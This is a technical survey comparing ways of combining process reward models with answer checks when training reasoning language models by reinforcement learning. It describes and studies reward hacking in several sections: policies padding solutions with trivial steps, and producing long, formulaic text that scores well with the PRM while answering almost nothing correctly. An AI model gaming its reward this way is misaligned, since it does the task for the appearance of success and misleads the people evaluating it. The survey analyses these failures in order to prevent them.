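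Suppose three of six solutions to the milk problem are right, so that right ones get a weight of +1 and wrong ones −1. Four of the six begin with the same line, "68 − 18 = 50", and three of those four are right. The line's total weight is 3 − 1 = 2. Giving the line a step reward of 0.75 in each of the four solutions would have the same effect, because its weight in each would be (0.75 − 0.5)/0.5 = 0.5, which again totals 2. The proof works the same way for any shared opening. It assumes that training makes one update per batch and averages the loss over tokens.

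During training of a 1.5-billion-parameter model with groups of six solutions, only 12 of 6,700 groups had no shared openings. A few identical words count as a shared opening, so this figure doesn't show how much of a typical solution gets a separate step reward. The shared portion grew as training made the policy's solutions more alike.

This hidden PRM estimates value by using the other solutions in the group as rollouts, so it has the same faults as rollout labels. For example, a wrong opening that often leads to the right answer gets a positive weight. Once two solutions diverge, each later step receives only its own solution's result.

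Sullivan and Koller also found that if one solution in a group is excellent but two others with the same opening fail, GRPO may make that opening less probable, and it counts the penalty once for each solution that shares the opening. Their remedy divides each segment's contribution by the number of solutions containing it. This raised the 1.5-billion-parameter model's average accuracy on five test sets from 48.4 to 55.8 percent, or from 53.9 to 57.4 percent when training also penalised drift from the original model. A small Llama model gained 1.6 points without the drift penalty and lost 0.2 with it.

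### A sum and a gate applied to the same solutions

A separate step score can be combined with the answer reward by adding the two or by using a *gate*, which rewards good steps only if the final answer is right. Suppose there are four eight-step solutions to one problem. The first is sound. The second reaches the right answer by faulty reasoning, and the process reward model (PRM) marks six of its steps as correct. The third is sound until an error in the last step. In the fourth, the PRM marks only two steps as correct.

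With equal weights, the summed reward is half the answer-check score plus half the share of approved steps. The gated reward here equals this sum when the answer is right and is zero when it is wrong.

| Solution | Sum | GRPO weight | Gate | GRPO weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound, right answer | 1 | +1.12 | 1 | +1.13 |
| Flawed, right answer | 0.875 | +0.76 | 0.875 | +0.86 |
| Slip in the last step | 0.4375 | −0.49 | 0 | −1.00 |
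| Mostly wrong | 0.125 | −1.39 | 0 | −1.00 |

The answer check alone would have given weights of +1, +1, −1 and −1. Both formulas give the sound solution more weight than the flawed one, but they still reinforce the flawed one. The gate reinforces it more strongly than the sum does, because it gives wrong answers no reward, which lowers the group's mean. The gate also gives a solution with seven sound steps and one slip the same weight as a mostly wrong solution, whereas the sum gives them different weights.

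Suppose instead that the PRM was trained using final answers and scores all eight steps of the flawed solution as correct. That solution then earns 1 under either formula, the same as the sound one. With the gate, the weights are the same as with the answer check alone. A gate stops a policy from earning reward for well-scored steps that lead to a wrong answer, but it inherits every mistake of the answer checker and can't detect a correct answer reached through flawed steps unless the step score does.

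How a gate divides the reward between the answer and the steps also matters. In *Reasoning Depth and Environment Complexity* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a right answer earns 0.2, a reasoning trace that completely matches the reference earns another 0.8, and a wrong answer earns nothing. Under this rule, the four solutions above would earn 1, 0.2, 0 and 0. The solution with a right answer but flawed reasoning would get a weight of −0.24, so training would discourage it. But if the group contained no sound solution and the rewards were 0.2, 0, 0 and 0, the flawed solution would get a weight of +1.73, and training would encourage it.

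Zhu and colleagues could require a complete match because the program that generated their logic puzzles also supplied the correct traces. They used this reward throughout and varied the difficulty and type of the training puzzles, so their experiments don't show how it compares with an answer-only reward or one with different weights.

### Sums with reference steps and with learned scores

*Reward Granularity in RLVR* compares different weights for the step score and the answer check in a summed reward, using a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on GSM8K. The step score came from a program rather than a PRM. The program compared the policy's calculations with those in the reference solution and took the share that matched, with a penalty for solutions more than 1.5 times as long as the reference.

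| Weight on the step score (λ) | Final-answer accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0 (answers only) | 53.75% |
| 0.1 | 49.30% |
| 0.5 | 57.40% |
| 0.9 | 61.10% |
| 1 (steps only) | 63.73% |

Accuracy rose with the weight on the steps, except for a dip between 0 and 0.1. The paper suggests that the two signals conflicted at 0.1, but each figure comes from one training run, so the dip could be chance. The policy could do well without a separate answer reward, which isn't surprising because the last calculation in a GSM8K reference solution usually produces the answer. The step reward gives credit for matching numbers even when the reasoning between them is unsound, and it can deny credit to a valid method that uses different calculations.

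Equal weights also worked in a medical task where experts had recorded the intermediate work. In *Process-Supervised Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Reliable Clinical Reasoning* (Lee, Yates and colleagues, 2026), a policy judges how strongly the evidence links a gene to a disease. It sends articles to other models, each of which looks for one kind of evidence. The step reward depends on the F1 score *s* between the policy's requests and those that the experts' records call for:

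8*s*³ − 4, minus 0.5 for each badly formatted request.

Cubing *s* makes a high reward hard to get, since half agreement earns −3 on a scale from −4 to 4. Accuracy was 75.0 percent with the combined reward and 73.2 percent with the outcome reward alone, a difference of about four cases in a test set of 220.

The same kind of sum did much worse with a learned PRM. In *Beyond Correctness*, Ye, Yu and colleagues (2025) added the average step score from Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B to the answer reward. All three policies they trained ended up 1.9 to 7.9 points less accurate than with answer-only GRPO. Solutions kept getting longer, while the policy's choice of words became almost fixed. Ye and colleagues concluded that the policy had learned to write wordy, repetitive steps because they raised its average score.

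An average step reward is easy to raise by adding trivial but true steps. If the PRM approves six of eight steps, the average is 0.75. Adding eight such steps raises it to 14/16, or 0.875, without correcting either mistake.

### How policies exploit step scores

*VeriGate* used the product of the PRM's step scores as the only reward, with no answer check. Multiplying the scores removes the incentive to pad but not the PRM's other weaknesses. The 1.5-billion-parameter policy trained this way scored 31.2 percent on GSM8K, compared with 71.1 percent after answer-only training, while a 7-billion-parameter policy lost less than a point.

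On problems selected for their difficulty, the PRM's scores rose quickly during this training while the share of right answers barely changed. The trained policy's solutions averaged 0.51 from the PRM used in training but 0.03 from Math-Shepherd's PRM. For a policy trained with VeriGate's method, the averages were 0.20 and 0.14. Both policies got fewer than 2 percent of the answers right, so the first policy earned its higher score from the training PRM by exploiting that PRM. The solutions that did this tended to be long, neatly numbered and full of stock phrases.

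DeepSeek cited this risk when it explained in January 2025 why it had not used a PRM to train R1. It also said that steps are hard to define in general reasoning, and that judging whether an intermediate step is correct is difficult because automatic labels may be poor and human labelling doesn't scale. A learned PRM would also need retraining as the policy found its weaknesses, which takes computing power and complicates training. DeepSeek accepted that PRMs can help to rank solutions and guide search, but considered the benefit too small for the extra computation. It did later train a policy against a learned judge for proofs, which have no final answer to check.

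### Letting the answer decide

Barrios and Jin (2026), in *Beyond Final Answers*, designed a partial gate called the *Causal Process Reward* for questions about images. If F is the F1 score between the policy's steps and a set of reference steps, the reward is

right answer: 0.65 + 0.35F

wrong answer: 0.3 × 0.35F.

Under Barrios and Jin's formula, a lucky guess with no matching steps earns 0.65, nearly two thirds of the maximum, while a wrong answer with perfectly matching steps earns about 0.1. Barrios and Jin argue that ordinary sums let a policy collect the answer reward by guessing and ignore the steps. Their formula has the same weakness, because it is an ordinary sum when the answer is right. Its discount on wrong answers protects against policies that imitate good steps without solving the problem.

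The reference steps also depend partly on final answers, because four models wrote the candidate steps after seeing the correct answer. A program then grouped similar steps, and a fifth model and then a person checked the result.

With a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, the gated reward gave 41.4 percent accuracy, lower than the 44.3 percent from answer-only rewards and the 44.9 percent from an additive reward. Training on answer rewards first and introducing the gated reward later raised accuracy to 47.5 percent. The answer-only and additive runs became unstable and had to stop early, so the differences in accuracy don't reflect the reward formulas alone.

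The method in *VeriGate* gates whole groups instead of single solutions. If a group contains both right and wrong answers, training is ordinary answer-only GRPO. The PRM comes in only when every answer is wrong. Each step j of solution i then receives the sum of the PRM scores from that step to the end,

cᵢⱼ = rᵢⱼ + rᵢ,ⱼ₊₁ + … + rᵢ,ₛ,

where s is the last step. Its weight is cᵢⱼ minus the mean of all such sums in the group, divided by their standard deviation. Averages over the paper's six test sets show how much the gate contributed for the 1.5-billion-parameter policy:

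| Reward | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Answer check only | 24.8% |
| Product of PRM scores, no gate | 10.0% |
| Product of PRM scores, with the gate | 26.7% |
| VeriGate's step weights, no gate | 21.7% |
| VeriGate | 27.8% |

The paper reports headline gains of about 20 percent for this policy and 12 percent for the 7-billion-parameter one, but these are averages of relative improvements. In percentage points, the gains were about 3.0 and 1.6, and more than two thirds of the smaller policy's gain came from one competition set. Without the gate, both ways of using the PRM did worse than the answer check alone.

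VeriGate also proves that shifting or rescaling all the sums in a group by the same amount doesn't change the update. Padding, however, changes the sums unevenly. Suppose that two wrong solutions have four and eight steps, and the PRM gives every step the same score of 0.9. The sums for their first steps are 3.6 and 7.2, and the mean of all twelve sums is 3.45. The first five steps of the longer solution therefore get positive weights, compared with only the first step of the shorter one.

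This method doesn't use the PRM in mixed groups, so it accepts every false positive there. It may help with false negatives, because it uses the PRM when the checker wrongly rejects a whole group. If some of those solutions are right and the PRM scores them highly, the policy can still learn from them.

### Limiting what a step score can change

A developer can instead use the PRM in every group but restrict its effect. Rezaei Ravari, Lehmann and Vahdati (2026), in *Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, add a bonus to the usual GRPO weight:

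final weight = answer weight + λ × (adjusted PRM score).

A solution with a correct final answer keeps its full PRM score. If the final answer is wrong, the adjustment subtracts the average PRM score of the wrong solutions in the group, so wrong solutions receive no bonus on average.

In one example, a policy had to find the largest value of (wx + xy + yz)/(w² + x² + y² + z²) for positive numbers. It assumed that all four numbers were equal and answered 3/4, but the true maximum is (1 + √5)/4, or about 0.81. The argument was fluent enough to get a PRM score of 0.736. The other wrong solutions also scored well, and subtracting the wrong group's average of 0.643 left an adjusted score of 0.093.

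The PRM score includes a stability penalty. The method divides the solution into blocks of three steps and lowers a block's score if its step scores vary widely. A 1.5-billion-parameter policy trained with the full method scored 74.9 percent on MATH-500, compared with 68.4 percent for answer-only training with the same number of samples. The policy scored 71.8 percent without the stability penalty and 67.8 percent without the adjustment for wrong answers. The gains were less consistent with a 7-billion-parameter policy, which scored 57.0 percent on the AMC 2023 competition, while one answer-only baseline scored 66.0 percent.

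The adjustment changes the average update, although Rezaei Ravari and colleagues say that it only makes the update less noisy. Giving every wrong solution the same bonus makes wrong answers as a class more probable, so removing the bonus changes what the policy learns. Removing it also widens the gap between right and wrong answers, which may explain much of the improvement. The method tolerates lucky solutions, as a sum does. If all the answers in a group are right, every solution with a positive PRM score receives a positive weight, however faulty its steps.

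HERO, which Tao, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Hybrid Reinforcement*, keeps right and wrong answers in separate bands. It uses a reward model that scores whole solutions, and the researchers leave step scores to future work, but the formula would accept either. Let *u* be the solution's score rescaled so that the lowest in its band is 0 and the highest is 1. The reward is

wrong answer: −α + 2α*u*

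right answer: 1 − β + 2β*u*.

With α and β both at 0.05, wrong answers receive rewards between −0.05 and 0.05 and right ones between 0.95 and 1.05, so no reward-model score can move a solution from one range to the other. But in a group with only wrong answers, GRPO's division by the standard deviation would scale these small reward differences up to the usual size, and the reward model's scores would determine which solutions are reinforced.

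Tao and colleagues designed HERO partly to deal with checkers that reject right answers. On 750 answers to problems that are hard to check, the best rule-based checker accepted none of the wrong answers but only 68.4 percent of the right ones. A reward model with a lenient threshold accepted 91.7 percent of the right answers but also 46.4 percent of the wrong ones. Under HERO, a right answer that the checker rejects can still get a positive weight if the checker rejects every solution in its group. If the checker accepts another solution in the group, the rejected answer's reward is at most 0.05 and its weight will usually be negative.

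A 4-billion-parameter Qwen policy was trained on easily checked problems. On four ordinary test sets, it averaged 62.0 percent with HERO, 58.3 percent with the checker alone and 56.4 percent with the reward model alone. On two test sets with hard-to-check answers, graded by GPT-4o, the averages were 66.3, 57.1 and 54.6 percent respectively. Most of the benefit came from giving different scores to different wrong answers, which is consistent with HERO helping with groups of answers that otherwise gave no signal. Replacing the 7-billion-parameter reward model with one ten times the size made little difference.

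### Choosing which solutions to learn from

In Ye and colleagues' own method, the *process consistency filter* (PROF), the policy generates more solutions than training needs, and the PRM's step scores help determine which ones to keep. The reward for each kept solution depends only on its final answer, not on its step scores.

PROF scores each solution by averaging its step scores, with a deduction if the solution has only one step or too many. It ranks correct and incorrect solutions separately, then keeps the highest-scoring correct ones and either the lowest-scoring incorrect ones or a random selection of them. It also keeps the numbers of correct and incorrect solutions as equal as possible. If 10 of 16 solutions are correct and training needs 8, PROF keeps the four highest-scoring correct solutions and four incorrect ones.

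| Policy | Answer check only | Sum with PRM score | PROF, random wrong solutions | PROF, lowest-scoring wrong solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 1.5 billion parameters | 37.2 | 35.3 | 40.2 | 39.6 |
| Qwen, 7 billion | 49.9 | 47.3 | 50.6 | 51.7 |
| Llama, 3 billion | 23.6 | 15.7 | 25.4 | 22.7 |

The figures are average accuracy on five test sets. Choosing wrong solutions at random was safer for the Llama policy, because the PRM was trained on Qwen solutions, which are written differently from Llama's. With a weaker PRM, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen policy still reached 51.0 percent. Right and wrong solutions had to be handled separately, because ranking them together discarded too many wrong ones.

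A policy gains much less from exploiting this PRM's errors than it would if its reward were the sum of the answer and step rewards. A high step score can get a right-answer solution into the training set, but can't increase its reward. PROF still keeps solutions that reach the right answer by luck if the PRM rates them highly. If only one solution in a group is right, PROF has to keep it even if the PRM rejects every step, because it needs a right answer to compare with the wrong ones. Such groups are common on hard problems, where right answers are also most likely to be lucky. The version that ranks wrong solutions also discards those with the most sound steps, so those steps don't get a negative weight, but the policy learns nothing about them.

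### Updating the PRM during training

PROF uses a fixed PRM, which may become less reliable as the policy's writing changes. PRIME, which Cui, Yuan and colleagues introduced in *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards* (2025), updates the PRM along with the policy. It uses an implicit PRM, which calculates step scores from the difference between two language models' log probabilities and needs only answer labels for training. For each batch, the answer checker marks the policy's new solutions, PRIME trains the PRM on these marks, and the updated PRM scores the same solutions token by token. PRIME then calculates one advantage from the token scores and another from the answer checks, and adds them.

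Continual updating addresses DeepSeek's concern about retraining, because the new labels come from answer checks that training needs anyway. If a policy finds a style that scores well but leads to wrong answers, the next updates lower that style's score, but they don't correct a style that reaches right answers through unsound steps. The checker marks those solutions as right, the PRM learns to score them highly, and the answer reward and step reward then both reinforce them. Ye and colleagues object that PRMs trained alongside the policy don't score steps accurately.

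### Gains in accuracy and gains in soundness

The results for VeriGate's six test sets, HERO and Rezaei Ravari and colleagues' method all count final answers. A policy could improve on these tests by finding more sound solutions or by becoming luckier. Four of the studies also measured something about the steps:

| Comparison with answer-only training | Accuracy | Measure of the steps | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
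| *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, λ = 0.9 | 53.8 → 61.1% | Solutions with valid reasoning | 40 → 60% |
| *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, steps only | 53.8 → 63.7% | Solutions with valid reasoning | 40 → 22% |
| Barrios and Jin, gated reward | 44.3 → 41.4% | F1 match with reference steps | 0.43 → 0.63 |
| Barrios and Jin, answers first, then gated | 44.3 → 47.5% | F1 match with reference steps | 0.43 → 0.63 |
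| Lee and colleagues, equal weights | 73.2 → 75.0% | F1 match with the experts' evidence requests | 0.39 → 0.52 |
| Ye and colleagues, PROF | 49.9 → 51.7% | Right answers with flawed reasoning | 8 → 6% |

Higher accuracy can come with less sound reasoning. The steps-only policy in *Reward Granularity in RLVR* had the highest accuracy but the lowest share of valid solutions, although the paper's abstract reports better step validity for it. Its solutions were also the longest, averaging six or seven more steps than the reference, and GPT-4o often found contradictions in them. Giving the answer a weight of just 0.1 shortened the solutions and produced the highest share of valid solutions of any trained policy. These measurements cover only 45 questions, so the 40 and 60 percent figures are 18 and 27 solutions.

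Barrios and Jin's gain is large, but their measure is close to what they rewarded. It checks whether the policy's steps resemble the reference steps in meaning, not whether they follow from one another. A person who reviewed 100 of the program's decisions about pairs of steps disagreed with 16, all of them cases where the program had found a match. The fraction of matched steps in the right order also fell during training, from 0.72 to 0.63. The medical study likewise tested the behaviour it had rewarded, but its measure has practical value of its own because a clinician needs to see which evidence supports a conclusion.

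Ye and colleagues' audit is the most direct measurement of false-positive solutions, because it looks for errors in solutions with right answers and its judge, Claude, wasn't part of the training reward. The audit found flawed reasoning in 26.3 percent of the right answers that the 7-billion-parameter policy gave before training. Discarding the half of those answers with the lowest PRM scores removed 65.9 percent of the flawed ones, compared with about 50 percent if half were discarded at random. About 18 percent of the remaining solutions would still be flawed.

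After training, the rate was 8 percent with answer-only GRPO and 6 percent with PROF. The figures suggest that most of the improvement came from rewarding right answers, although the audits before and after training may not have covered the same problems. The step scores contributed a further two percentage points, as measured by a judge that Ye and colleagues call approximate.
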